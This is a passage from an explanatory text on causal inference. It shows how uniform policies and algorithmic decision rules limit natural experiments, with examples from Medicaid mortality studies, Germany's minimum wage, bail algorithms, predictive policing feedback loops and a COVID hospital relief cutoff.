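The lottery provided very little evidence about deaths. About 0.8 percent of the people who were not drawn died over roughly 16 months. Winners were 0.032 points more likely to survive, which gives an effect of 0.032 ÷ 0.25 = 0.13 points for insurance. The standard error was 0.27, so the 95 percent interval runs from 0.66 points fewer deaths (a four-fifths reduction) to 0.40 points more (an increase of half). As a rule of thumb, a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times its standard error, which here is 0.76 points. The Oregon study could therefore have reliably detected a reduction in deaths only if Medicaid had prevented nearly all of them.

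People still cite the lottery as proof that Medicaid saves no lives. The Cato Institute's June 2025 *Letter to the Editor*, a response to Wyse and Meyer, called Oregon the best evidence available and stressed that it had found no improvement in mortality. Randomization makes the lottery more trustworthy than a comparison of states. But Wyse and Meyer's 21 percent reduction would be 0.17 percentage points in Oregon, close to the 0.13 that the lottery estimated. The two results are compatible, but only Wyse and Meyer's study was large enough to distinguish an effect of that size from zero.

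Even a bigger lottery in Oregon would have missed any benefit that winners and losers shared. Medicaid expansion seems to have kept some hospitals open, for example, and both groups used the same hospitals. A comparison of whole states would include that benefit.

### If every state had expanded at once

Suppose the Court had upheld the requirement and every state had expanded Medicaid in January 2014. D would be 0 for every state before that date and 1 afterward, so for each later year we could estimate only the sum b(t) + τ. In Miller and colleagues' sample, the death rate rose by about 0.2 points in the expansion states. We could not tell whether aging added 0.33 points and Medicaid removed 0.13, or aging added 0.2 and Medicaid did nothing. As with the 100 towns that all had the job program, more records would not separate the two effects.

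Researchers could have tried to forecast b(t) without a control group, since death rates are known to rise with age. But the forecast would have had to be very accurate. Overstating the death rate without Medicaid by 8 percent would double Miller and colleagues' estimate, and understating it by the same amount would reduce the estimate to zero. An error of only 2.5 percent would do the same to Wyse and Meyer's estimate. Their data run to March 2022, and no forecast made in 2013 would have included the COVID-19 pandemic.

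Researchers could still have used Delaware, Massachusetts, New York and Vermont as a comparison group that did not change in 2014, because those states had already covered most of these adults. But that works only if the benefits of the earlier coverage had stopped growing by then, and Miller and colleagues found benefits still growing in the fourth year. The whole estimate would also have depended on a few northeastern states, which were available for comparison only because states had chosen different policies in the past.

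The federal tax agency wrote to a random sample of taxpayers who were subject to a penalty for being uninsured. According to Miller and colleagues, the letters led more people to get insurance and reduced deaths among those aged 45 to 64. Because only some taxpayers were sent letters, researchers could learn what insurance does even though the penalty applied nationwide. But a reminder that persuades a few people to enroll can't reproduce everything that happens when a whole state expands coverage.

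### A law that bites harder in some places

Germany introduced its first national minimum wage, of €8.50 an hour, on January 1, 2015. *The effect of the minimum wage introduction in Germany* (2021) puts that at about 57 percent of the median hourly wage. No state could opt out, so researchers could not compare states that had the law with states that did not.

Researchers could still compare places by how strongly the law affected them, which economists call its bite. One common measure is the percentage by which an area's total wages would have to rise to bring everyone up to the minimum. Suppose everyone in two towns works the same hours and earns either €6.80 or €17. If one worker in ten earns the lower wage, the bite is about 1 percent. If half do, it is about 7 percent. In an exposure design, researchers test whether wages and jobs changed more after 2015 in towns where the bite was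 larger. In the equation above, D becomes the local bite multiplied by 1 after the law and by 0 before it.

*Reallocation Effects of the Minimum Wage* (Dustmann, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) used differences in exposure to Germany's new minimum wage, both between areas and between individual workers. The minimum affected 15 percent of employees. Many Germans had come to see it as necessary because collective agreements, which had long set wage floors in practice, covered only about 55 percent of workers by 2015, down from 82 percent in 1996, according to a 2020 presentation by Dustmann and colleagues.

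They found that the law raised wages and did not lower employment. It also led low-paid workers to move from smaller to larger employers and from less productive to more productive ones, which accounts for up to 17 percent of the increase in wages. An analyst with only national averages would have had trouble linking these moves to the law, because workers change employers all the time. The exposure design recovers a lot of information from a uniform policy, provided that wages and employment would otherwise have followed similar paths in high-bite and low-bite areas.

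### The missing intercept

What it can't recover is any effect that the law had on every area equally. Write the growth of employment in a district as

growth = c + m + k × bite,

where c is the growth that would have happened without the law, m is the law's effect on all districts alike, and k is the additional effect of each point of local bite. Suppose there are two districts of equal size with bites of 1 and 5, and k is −0.2. All three rows below fit the same observed growth.

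| Growth without the law (c) | Effect shared by all districts (m) | Observed growth, bite of 1 | Observed growth, bite of 5 | Average effect of the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 1.8% | 1.0% | −0.6 points |
| 3% | −1 point | 1.8% | 1.0% | −1.6 points |
| 1% | +1 point | 1.8% | 1.0% | +0.4 points |

Comparing the districts gives the right value of k in every row, since growth differs by 0.8 points and the bite by 4. But the law reduces employment in the first two rows and raises it in the third. Economists call this problem the missing intercept. The slope of the line through the districts is k, and its height at a bite of zero is c + m, which is 2 percent in every row. Even looking at a district with no low-paid workers wouldn't separate c from m, because the law's nationwide effects reach that district too.

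Such shared effects could raise m if better-paid workers spend more on goods made all over the country, or lower it if a supermarket chain responds to higher costs by cutting staff in every branch. Dustmann and colleagues' employment result therefore shows only that jobs did not disappear faster among the workers and areas the law affected most. A big national loss seems unlikely, since German employment kept growing after 2015, but that is a judgment about c that no comparison between districts can confirm. Jobs that move between districts would also distort the comparison, as they did with the job program.

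The Medicaid studies have the same gap. In 2014 the Affordable Care Act also introduced subsidies for private insurance and a penalty for going without insurance, in every state. Their effects are part of b(t), so they drop out when researchers compare states, just as the interest rate drops out when researchers compare inflation between cities. The estimate of 19,200 deaths prevented covers only the Medicaid expansion, and comparing states can't show how many deaths the whole law prevented.

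One way to fill the gap is to model the whole economy. Roth, Ahlfeldt and colleagues (2026) do this for Germany in *Spatial Heterogeneity in Reallocation Effects of the Minimum Wages*, using a model in which employers have some power to set wages, to study how the movement of workers varied across the country. Such a model can also produce a national total, but the total depends on assumptions about prices, demand and migration that the regional data can't fully test. The other way is to compare Germany with countries that did not introduce a legal minimum wage in 2015, such as Austria and Denmark. Their employment is a rough guide to what Germany's would have been without one, because employment in each country also changes for other reasons. This comparison would no longer be possible if one authority set wages in all three.

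### States as laboratories

In 1932 the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required a license to make and sell ice. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, arguing that a single state could serve as a laboratory, trying new social and economic policies without risk to the rest of the country. Americans have defended state independence in these terms ever since. But in a laboratory the experimenter assigns the treatments, while Ohio chose to expand Medicaid and Texas chose not to.

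States choose their own policies, often for reasons connected to the outcomes researchers want to study. Timothy Besley and Anne Case made this argument in *Unnatural Experiments?* (2000), using state programs that compensate injured workers. The economic and political conditions that shape a state's benefits also affect its wages and employment, so researchers can easily mistake the effect of those conditions for the effect of the benefits. Suppose states tend to raise their minimum wage when business is good. Employment in those states would have grown by 3 percent without the increase, but grows by 2 percent with it. In the other states, employment grows by 1 percent. The increase reduces employment growth by one percentage point, but difference-in-differences shows a gain of one point. Each state is acting a little like the central bank, adjusting its policy to economic conditions.

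The Medicaid comparison is open to the same objection. The states that expanded were somewhat richer on average, and fewer of their residents in Miller and colleagues' sample had been uninsured. The states that refused were mostly in the South and Midwest. It helps that the decision depended heavily on which party governed the state, and party control has no obvious link to whether death rates among poor 60-year-olds were about to rise. Expanding first in the states where Medicaid would prevent the most deaths might have produced worse evidence, for the same reason that the perfect doctor's choice of patients exaggerated the drug's benefits.

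States also influence one another. People can move to a state with better benefits, though Miller and colleagues cite evidence that few moved to get Medicaid. Legislators copy policies that seem to have worked elsewhere, and each state that copies a policy leaves the comparison group. Legislators may also wait for other states to go first, which is one reason to suspect that separate governments experiment too little.

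Researchers also have only fifty states to compare. Wyse and Meyer had about 66 times as many people as Miller and colleagues, yet their confidence interval still runs from almost no effect to a large one. People in the same state share its economy, hospitals and drug epidemics, so adding a thousand Ohioans to the data reveals little about how Ohio would have fared under another policy. Suppose 25 states expand Medicaid and 25 do not, and each state's death rate drifts by about 4 percent for reasons specific to that state. Even with perfect records on every resident, the standard error of the difference between the groups would be 4 × √(1/25 + 1/25), or about 1.1 percent. The margin of error would be about 2.2 percent, close to what Wyse and Meyer report.

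The effective number may be smaller still because neighboring states share many of the same shocks. When Miller and colleagues treated the country as nine regions instead of separate states, one standard method gave a 2.6 percent probability of seeing a result this large by chance. Another method, designed for small numbers of groups, gave 5.1 percent, just above the usual threshold for statistical significance.

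So a uniform policy would replace a few dozen muddled experiments that were still good enough to reveal a benefit concealed by a rising death rate.

The states that refused to expand Medicaid may soon be useful for comparison again. A new federal rule will require many adults covered through the expansion to document 80 hours a month of work, study or community service to keep their coverage. AcademyHealth (2026), a health research organization, notes that Medicaid has never imposed such a condition on this scale. Because the rule applies in all the expansion states, comparing them with one another will reveal little about its overall effect. Few adults in the states that never expanded are subject to the rule, so poor residents of those states may be the best available guide to what would have happened without it.

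## Bail decisions: judges' disagreements as a test of an algorithm

Two judges in the same courthouse, applying the same law, often treat similar defendants differently. Economists have used those disagreements to test whether an algorithm would make better bail decisions than the judges.

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Often the judge sets bail, money the defendant forfeits by not returning to court, and people who can't raise it stay in jail. Judges make millions of these decisions a year, each of which depends on a guess about what the defendant would do if free. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) asked whether an algorithm could guess better than judges.

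### Outcomes that only release reveals

A court can find out whether a defendant would return to court only if the judge releases them. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this problem in a 2017 paper, *The Selective Labels Problem*. In machine learning, a label is the outcome an algorithm learns to predict, and here the judges' decisions determine which defendants have a label.

Collecting more court records doesn't help, because judges don't decide at random whom to release. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in the courts, point out that a judge can consider things missing from the data, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. Suppose 100 young men have the same charge and the same criminal record. A judge jails the 40 who seem evasive and releases the other 60, of whom 12 miss their trial. An algorithm trained on these records would estimate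 the risk at 12 in 60, or 20 percent, for all 100 men. The records can't show whether that is right, because they don't include what the 40 jailed men would have done if released. If the judge reads people well, perhaps 20 of the 40 would have missed their trial, and releasing everyone would lead to 32 missed trials instead of the predicted 20. If the 40 were only nervous, the prediction of 20 would be about right.

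### Asking the algorithm whom else it would jail

Kleinberg and colleagues used more than 750,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. Judges had released about 74 percent of the defendants, and about 15 percent of those released missed a court date. New York law required judges to consider only the risk of missing court, so the study's main results use "crime" to mean missing court. The algorithm predicted how likely defendants were to miss court from their age, charges and record. It combined many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it.

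The test relied on judges taking turns on duty. Someone arrested in Brooklyn on a Tuesday night gets whichever judge is working, so judges who cover the same courthouse and shifts see similar defendants over time. Some release a larger share than others. In an invented example, two judges each see 1,000 defendants.

| | Released | Missed court | Share of released who missed court |
|---|---|---|---|
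| Lenient judge | 900 | 135 | 15% |
| Strict judge | 800 | 96 | 12% |
| Lenient judge, after the algorithm jails 100 more | 800 | 80 | 10% |

The last row is a calculation made afterwards. A researcher takes the 900 people the lenient judge released, ranks them by predicted risk and removes the riskiest 100. All 900 went free, so the researcher can look up who missed court and never has to guess what a jailed person would have done. Of the 100 removed, 55 missed court, which leaves 80 among the other 800. The strict judge also released 800 people, but 96 of them missed court, so the algorithm chose better.

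Kleinberg and colleagues sorted the judges into five groups by leniency. The most lenient group released about 83 percent of defendants. The next group jailed about 7 more in every 100, and its rate of missed appearances was about 10 percent lower. If the algorithm had chosen whom to jail from among the defendants the most lenient group released, it could have matched that reduction by jailing fewer than 3 more in every 100. Jailing about 7 more would have lowered the rate by about 20 percent.

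The comparison assumes that the judges see similar defendants and that lenient judges aren't unusually good at spotting risks missing from the data. If they are, they have already jailed the people the algorithm would have missed, and the comparison overstates how well the algorithm performs.

The study's best-known results are that the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7 percent with no change in the jailing rate, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in crime. Kleinberg and colleagues also found reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime, and found that the algorithm could achieve them while narrowing racial disparities.

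In this simulation the algorithm reconsiders every defendant, including those the judges jailed, so Kleinberg and colleagues had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded characteristics. This assumption may fail for the evasive young men, although part of the gain remained when they assumed that jailed defendants were riskier than similar released defendants. Cutting jailing by 41.9 percent would also lower the jailed share from about 26 percent to 15 percent, below the 17 percent jailed by the most lenient group of judges. The judges' disagreements therefore provide good evidence about whom else to jail, but much weaker evidence about whom else to release.

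Ashesh Rambachan reached a more guarded conclusion. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, Rambachan estimates that at least 20 percent of New York's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, but that replacing judges entirely would have ambiguous effects.

Researchers also use differences in leniency to learn how jail affects people. Being assigned a lenient judge serves as an instrument for release, as winning the lottery did for insurance in Oregon. The results would be misleading if the same judge also sentenced the defendant. In a 2018 study of Philadelphia and Miami, Will Dobbie, Jacob Goldin and Crystal Yang used this method and found that release made defendants less likely to plead guilty and more likely to have a job later.

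### When the algorithm decides every case

Suppose a city replaces its judges with an algorithm, version 1, which jails 200 of every 1,000 defendants. Of the 800 it releases, 80 miss court. A few years later, engineers propose version 2, which would also jail 200 people. It would release 50 of the people version 1 jails and jail 50 others in their place.

Version 1's records show that 15 of the people whom version 2 would newly jail missed court. There are no such records for the 50 people whom version 2 would newly release. Anywhere from 0 to 50 of them might miss court, so the total under version 2 would be between 65 (80 − 15) and 115 (80 − 15 + 50). Version 2 could be somewhat better than version 1 or a good deal worse, and records from another million defendants wouldn't narrow the range. If judges were still deciding, some of them would have released people like those 50, and the city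 could look up what happened.

In *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024) show that a comparison like this can ignore the cases that both policies treat alike, such as the 150 people both versions would jail. Their method gives a narrower range for the difference in performance than estimating each policy's performance separately and subtracting. Evaluators can narrow the range further only by adding assumptions or finding an instrument, which in bail research is usually the difference between judges' release rates.

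A version 3 that only jailed more people would be easy to test, because version 1 released all of them and their outcomes are on file. So the city can check proposals to be harsher, but not proposals to be more lenient. Missed court dates will also show when the algorithm wrongly releases a certain kind of defendant, but nothing in the records will show when it wrongly jails them. Retraining the algorithm only on its own records could therefore reveal that it had been too lenient with some group, but not that it had been too harsh.

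*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) suggests that where experts consistently make the same decision, an algorithm can learn from their agreement in place of the missing outcome. If twenty judges would each jail a certain kind of defendant, that is some evidence that such defendants are dangerous, although the judges may share a prejudice. If twenty courtrooms ran the same software, their agreement would provide no more evidence than one courtroom's decision.

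The judges' old records would help for a while, as the pre-policy records did for the 100 towns. An auditor could also study people who scored just below a published cutoff for jail, but doing so would reveal little about people who scored far above it.

### Patrols that confirm their own records

Police departments face a related problem when they use past crime data to decide where to patrol. Officers mostly discover crimes in the places they visit, and those discoveries determine where they patrol next. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, showed how this can go wrong even when the police accurately record everything they find.

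In their model, one officer covers two neighborhoods, A and B. An urn contains balls of two colors, with one color for each neighborhood. Each day the officer draws a ball, patrols the neighborhood of that color and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, a new ball of the same color goes into the urn. The share of B balls is both the department's estimate of B's share of crime and the chance that the officer patrols B the next day. Ideally the share of B balls would settle at B's true share of crime.

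Suppose a patrol finds a crime 10 percent of the time in A and 11 percent of the time in B. If s is B's current share of the balls, the chance that the next new ball is a B ball is

0.11s / (0.11s + 0.10(1 − s)).

This comes to 52.4 percent when s is 50 percent, 72.0 percent when s is 70 percent, and 90.8 percent when s is 90 percent. The new balls always favor B by more than the existing ones do, so B's share drifts upward. Ensign and colleagues prove that it ends at 100 percent, which means B eventually gets all of the patrols even though it has about 52 percent of the crime.

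The problem remains even when both neighborhoods have the same crime rate. New balls then match the urn's current mix on average, so a lopsided urn has no tendency to return to an even split. If the urn starts with one ball of each color, every long-run split between the two neighborhoods is equally likely. An officer who picked a neighborhood by coin flip each day would soon learn that the two crime rates were the same.

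Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with figures from Oakland, California. They started the urn with 609 and 379 balls, the numbers of past incidents in the two neighborhoods with the most police records. Estimates of drug use, based partly on a public health survey, implied that the first neighborhood should get 56.7 percent of the patrols. In the simulations, it ended up with all the patrols. Including crime reports from residents reduced the error but did not remove it, even under the generous assumption that people report crime equally reliably everywhere.

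Their correction is to discard more of the discoveries from heavily patrolled places. If the officer goes to A 90 percent of the time, the department keeps only 10 percent of the crimes discovered there and 90 percent of those discovered in B. With the crime rates above, the expected number of crimes kept per day is 0.9 × 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.0090 for A and 0.1 × 0.11 × 0.9 = 0.0099 for B. The ratio is 10 to 11, which matches the ratio of the crime rates. Survey researchers similarly give less weight to people who were more likely to be sampled.

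In simulations, the correction brought the urn close to the true crime rates. It also worked on PredPol, a commercial program that the Los Angeles police used, though with a lot of noise. But the correction depends on overlap, meaning that every neighborhood must have some chance of a visit, because a neighborhood that officers never visit produces no discoveries to reweight. Ensign and colleagues' simulated officers chose a neighborhood at random, in proportion to its predicted crime, while PredPol sent officers to the areas with the highest predictions. The correction also assumes that officers find crime at its true rate, so it would not remove the bias if they searched harder in one neighborhood than in the other.

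### Judges who see the score only sometimes

The tools American courts now use advise judges rather than replace them, and most are much simpler than the New York algorithm. The widely used Public Safety Assessment (PSA), for example, adds up points for nine factors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, that found accuracy scores from 0.64 to 0.73. These scores mean that, given one defendant who goes on to reoffend or miss court and one who doesn't, a tool rates the first as riskier 64 to 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin flip.

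Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. One reason is that judges often overrule them. How a court presents the information also matters. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes how judges in Kentucky changed their bail decisions when the state added recommendations to the risk predictions they already received.

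Judges can also produce evidence about an algorithm by overruling it, because when they release someone against its advice, others can observe what that person does. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* describes a study of one US city by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang. They compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate, and 90 percent of the judges did worse. The other 10 percent did better, so a city that stopped all its judges from overruling the algorithm would lose those judges' better results.

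The obvious way to test a tool's effect on judges is to show them its score in some cases and not in others. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers gave one judge the PSA score in even-numbered cases and withheld it in odd-numbered ones. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues analyzed the trial and found that the scores did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Following the tool alone would generally have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge.

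Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that a trial like this may not reveal how the judge would act if the court adopted the tool for every case. A judge who sees a score half the time may ignore it in order to treat all defendants the same way, and might come to rely on a score that was always there. In one of their models, the probability that a judge follows a recommendation they would otherwise reject is

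J = b + a × e,

where e is the share of earlier cases in which the judge saw a score, b is how responsive the judge is to begin with, and a is how much responsiveness grows with exposure. Suppose b is 0.2 and a is 0.6, and that following the tool every time would raise the share of defendants jailed by 10 points. In a trial that shows the score in half of the cases, J is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the measured effect is 5 points. Under full adoption J is 0.8 and the effect is 8 points.

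The error can also go the other way. If judges tire of high-risk warnings and follow fewer of them as they see more, the trial will overstate the effect. Raji and Liu simulated these reactions by reassigning the Dane County cases to imaginary judges. Changing how many scores each judge saw altered the estimated effect by up to ten times for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. They assumed the reactions rather than observed them, so the simulation shows only how large the problem could be.

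An earlier test of the Dane County data found no sign that a score in one case affected decisions in others. Raji and Liu point out that the test only reshuffled the order of the cases. The judge saw scores in half of the cases regardless of their order, so the test could not detect whether the share of cases with scores affected the judge's decisions.

Their remedy is to randomize judges as well as cases, so that some judges always see the score and others never do. As with spillovers between towns, the comparison has to be made at a higher level, in this case between judges rather than between cases. That requires a good number of judges, and it has to happen before the whole system adopts the tool. Afterwards every judge has the score, and taking it away from a judge who has used it for ten years might not restore how that judge used to decide.

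### The case for consistency

For defendants, disagreement between judges is mostly bad. In the invented example with two judges, about 100 people in every 1,000 go home or to jail depending on which judge is on duty. Real judges also differ widely. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* reports that 15 percent of judges follow a tool's release recommendations less than 40 percent of the time, while 22 percent follow them more than 70 percent of the time. A judge's age and previous occupation, which have nothing to do with the defendant, help predict how often the judge follows them.

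An algorithm gives the same answer to the same facts at any time of day. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), two of Kleinberg's co-authors, count this consistency as a modest point in favor of algorithms. The advantage is modest because an algorithm can be consistently wrong. A defendant whom one judge would wrongly jail might be assigned a different judge, but an algorithm would make the same mistake in every courtroom.

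Still, the evidence from judges' disagreements is a poor reason to keep them. They are an inefficient experiment because they leave many people's freedom to luck and provide no evidence about defendants whom every judge would jail. If the algorithm randomly released 10 of the 200 people it would otherwise jail, luck would change the outcome for 10 of every 1,000 defendants, instead of the 100 affected by judges' disagreements. The city would also learn about kinds of defendants whom no judge releases. But some of those 10 might commit serious crimes, and the city would have to explain why it had released people its own algorithm had rated dangerous.

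## Hospital relief money: comparisons created by an algorithm's own rule

Replacing judges with an algorithm would end the comparisons that come from judges' disagreements, but the algorithm might create its own. Narita and Yata (2021), in *Algorithm is Experiment*, argue that almost every algorithm does. Unlike a judge, an algorithm acts only on its recorded inputs. If it treats two cases with the same inputs differently, it must have used a random number. If it treats two nearly identical cases differently, they fall on opposite sides of a cutoff that had to be set somewhere. An AI system that set policy everywhere would also be an algorithm, so on this view it would generate natural experiments wherever it acted.

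### The approximate propensity score

Let A(x) be the chance that an algorithm recommends treatment for a case with inputs x. A rule such as "pay the hospital if its profit margin is 3 percent or less" makes A(x) either 0 or 1, so overlap fails. Narita and Yata replace A(x) with what they call the approximate propensity score, the average chance of treatment in a shrinking neighborhood of x:

p(x) = the limit, as δ shrinks to 0, of the average of A over all points within distance δ of x.

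p(x) is 1 well inside the eligible area, where all nearby points are eligible, and 0 well outside it, where none are. On a straight stretch of the boundary, half the nearby points are eligible, so p(x) is ½. At a corner where a case only just meets two separate conditions, p(x) is ¼. If the algorithm flips a fair coin for some kinds of case, p(x) is ½ for all of them.

Narita and Yata prove that the data identify the effect of the recommendation at x only where p(x) lies strictly between 0 and 1. At such points the data do identify it, as long as average outcomes would otherwise change smoothly across the boundary. Algorithms that give every case the same recommendation, which Narita and Yata call trivial, have no such points. A uniform policy is trivial in this sense, because it has no boundary and p(x) is 1 everywhere.

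For a rule with no randomness, p(x) is strictly between 0 and 1 only on the boundary, which is a line or surface with no thickness. The data therefore can't identify the average effect for any group of cases that extends even slightly beyond the boundary without further assumptions. Random assignment, such as by coin flip, makes it possible to identify the effect for every kind of case it covers.

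An auditor can use the method without working out where the boundary lies. For each hospital, the auditor simulates thousands of hospitals with slightly different inputs, runs the rule on them and records the share that qualify. This share approximates the hospital's p(x). The auditor drops hospitals with a share of 0 or 1 because they are too far from the boundary. For the rest, the auditor uses a regression that controls for the share to estimate how much funding and patient numbers differ between eligible and ineligible hospitals. Dividing the difference in patients by the difference in funding gives the effect of the money, with eligibility as the instrument for funding.

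The auditor also has to choose a radius, which sets how much the imaginary hospitals may differ from the real one. A larger radius brings in more real hospitals, but those on either side of the boundary are less alike. Narita and Yata tested this trade-off on simulated data with 10,000 people and 100 inputs. An algorithm decided treatment for 99 percent of the people, a coin flip decided it for the rest, and the true effect was about 0.56. An estimate from the coin-flip group alone was typically off by 0.40. Adding the people near the algorithm's boundary, with a radius of 0.1 standard deviations, cut the typical error to 0.17. But with a radius of 1, the method's 95 percent intervals contained the true effect only 37 percent of the time.

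### What the money did for hospitals near the line

Congress set aside $175 billion for American health care providers during the COVID-19 pandemic. In June 2020 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced that $10 billion of it would go to hospitals that treat many poor patients. According to the American Hospital Association (AHA 2020), a hospital needed a score of at least 20.2 percent on an official measure of how many low-income patients it treats, at least $25,000 of uncompensated care per bed, and a profit margin of 3 percent or less. Hospitals that met all three conditions got between $5 million and $50 million, depending on their size and their share of low-income patients. Other hospitals got nothing from this round.

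Narita and Yata used public cost reports from 2018 to reconstruct which hospitals qualified and how much each was due. Eligibility raised funding by about $14 million on average. They then estimated how the money affected the number of patients with confirmed or suspected COVID-19 in the week starting July 31.

| Comparison | Hospitals | Extra patients per $1 million | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
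| Funding against patients, no adjustment | 3,532 | 5.58 | 4.2 to 6.9 |
| Same, adjusting for the rule's three inputs | 3,532 | 3.25 | 1.5 to 5.0 |
| Eligibility as instrument, no adjustment | 3,532 | 2.77 | 1.6 to 3.9 |
| Controlling for the score, radius 0.01 | 73 | −1.03 | −12.1 to 10.0 |
| Controlling for the score, radius 0.05 | 392 | −3.10 | −12.9 to 6.7 |
| Controlling for the score, radius 0.1 | 719 | −2.91 | −9.9 to 4.1 |
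| Controlling for the score, radius 0.5 | 1,947 | −0.31 | −2.7 to 2.1 |

The patient numbers are totals over seven days, so 5.58 means about 0.8 of a bed a day on average. Eligible hospitals averaged 137 patients on this measure and ineligible hospitals 98. But hospitals that serve poor neighborhoods would probably have had more COVID-19 patients even without the money, and the unadjusted estimate includes this difference in the money's effect. When Narita and Yata control for the score, the apparent benefit disappears. They conclude that the money had little or no effect on how many patients hospitals took in, and their results are similar for later weeks up to April 2021.

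The evidence against the figure of 5.58 is stronger than the evidence for zero. At the smallest radii, the intervals are so wide that they include both figures. At the largest, the estimate is fairly precise, but the hospitals on the two sides differ measurably in their finances, which is the kind of bias the method should remove. The radius of 0.1 is a reasonable compromise because the hospitals on either side look similar and the interval excludes 5.58, but it doesn't exclude a gain of three or four patients per million dollars.

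HHS also changed the rule before the week that Narita and Yata studied. On July 10 it loosened the profit test, as Perleoni and Marquez report in *HHS Announces $4 Billion in Provider Relief Fund Allocations*. This added 215 hospitals, according to NACo's *HHS announces $4 billion in additional relief to health care providers*. These hospitals had failed only the profit test in June, perhaps narrowly, so many of them may be in the comparison group. If they already had their money by August, the comparison would understate its effect. The number of patients is also an incomplete measure of success, because Congress wanted to keep struggling hospitals from closing.

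An earlier payment from the same fund had no such boundary. According to MACPAC's *COVID Relief Funding for Medicaid Providers* (2021), HHS began in April 2020 by giving $30 billion to all providers enrolled in Medicare, in proportion to their Medicare revenue. No enrolled hospital narrowly missed qualifying, so comparing hospitals just on either side of a boundary can't estimate what that $30 billion achieved.

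### The effect at an optimizer's boundary

Nobody had set the hospital rule's 3 percent limit at the point where another grant would stop being worth its cost, so the rule's effect at that limit could have been almost anything. An AI system that set policy well would put its limits at such points, and comparisons around those limits would then be much less informative.

Treating a case with inputs x has a benefit τ(x) and a cost c, measured in the same units. A perfect system treats exactly those cases where τ(x) > c, so τ(x) is above c just inside the boundary and at or below c just outside it. If τ changes smoothly, it must equal c on the boundary. (If τ jumped there, the discontinuity method would fail too, because it relies on the same smoothness.) An auditor who measures the effect at the boundary will therefore find c, however much or little good the program does overall.

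Ghosh and Wager (2025) show in *Non-parametric Causal Inference in Dynamic Thresholding Designs* that the jump at a cutoff equals the gain per additional person treated when the cutoff moves slightly to let more people in. Letting more people in is worthwhile exactly when the jump exceeds the cost of treatment. Once a system has moved the cutoff as far as is worthwhile, the jump equals the cost.

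Suppose a training program costs $2,000 per person. The system scores applicants from 0 to 100 and admits those who score above 50, the point at which the benefit equals the cost. Each further point adds $10 to the benefit in city A and $200 in city B. If the admitted applicants are spread evenly between 50 and 100, the average benefit is $2,250 in A and $7,000 in B. After costs, the program gains $250 per person in A and $5,000 in B, but a regression discontinuity at the cutoff estimates a benefit of $2,000 in both. As with the central bank, the auditor recovers a number from the decision-maker's own objective, in this case the program's cost.

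The discontinuity is still a useful check on whether the system is well calibrated at the margin, because a real system acts on predicted benefits and its predictions can be wrong. If the jump were only $500, the system would be overestimating the benefit for borderline applicants and admitting too many of them. When the system uses several inputs, many different kinds of people fall near the boundary, and the benefit should equal c for all of them. An auditor who found a jump of $3,500 for rural applicants and $500 for urban ones would know that the system should admit more rural applicants and fewer urban ones.

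The comparison at the cutoff can't check the cases where the system is most confident. In a hypothetical city C, the true benefit is $2,000 at the cutoff score of 50 and falls by $100 for each point above it, while the system predicts that the benefit rises. The jump at the cutoff is still $2,000, so the system passes the test, but admitted applicants are $500 worse off on average, and those with the highest scores lose about $3,000 each.

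The auditor has to extrapolate to say anything about these applicants. *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification* (2026) studies whether a government should raise one of the two cutoffs that students must exceed to enter a program. The data identify the program's effect on students at the boundary, but the decision depends on its effect on everyone who would lose their place. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) handles a similar choice by assuming a limit on how quickly outcomes can change with the score. In the training example, if the benefit can change by at most $100 per point, it must lie between $1,000 and $3,000 at a score of 60, and between −$2,000 and $6,000 at a score of 90. The auditor has no data for estimating the limit itself.

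Budget changes would let the auditor estimate the effect at more scores. Suppose a cut forces the system to admit only people who gain at least $2,200. The cutoff would move to 70 in city A and 51 in city B, and the auditor could measure the effect again at each new cutoff. Governments often change their budgets for reasons that have little to do with any one program, but an AI system with a stable objective and a stable budget might not move its cutoffs.

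### What the auditor has to have

The method needs a rule that the auditor can rerun, a log of inputs and recommendations, applicants who can't game the cutoff, and no large spillovers. The hospital rule did well on most of these. It consisted of three published numbers, and anyone could look up the inputs.

Narita and Yata urge organizations to record the algorithm in a form others can simulate, along with the inputs it used. They also advise keeping each of its recommendations, even when a human overrules it. An auditor can then use the recommendation as an instrument for the treatment people actually got. If the agency kept only the final decisions, the auditor would have to compare people officials chose to treat with people they chose not to treat, and the officials' reasons could bias the result.

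Staff can't be relied on to keep such records by hand. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a trial in which child-protection teams could see an algorithm's risk score for some randomly chosen cases. The teams' notes mention the score in at least 73 percent of those cases. Some teams may have looked at the score and forgotten to note it, so nobody can tell exactly how often they used it, which an automatic log would have shown.

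An outsider may learn little from even complete logs. The systems that choose what people see online often assign content with known probabilities, as Dimmery and Munger (2025) discuss in *Enough?*. A company could publish those probabilities for a million users under a label such as "XUserThreshold03", and researchers would still not know what the treatment was or who the users were. Engineers also add ad hoc rules that block some of the actions a model proposes, so the model's probabilities no longer determine who gets the treatment, and an auditor needs to see those rules too.

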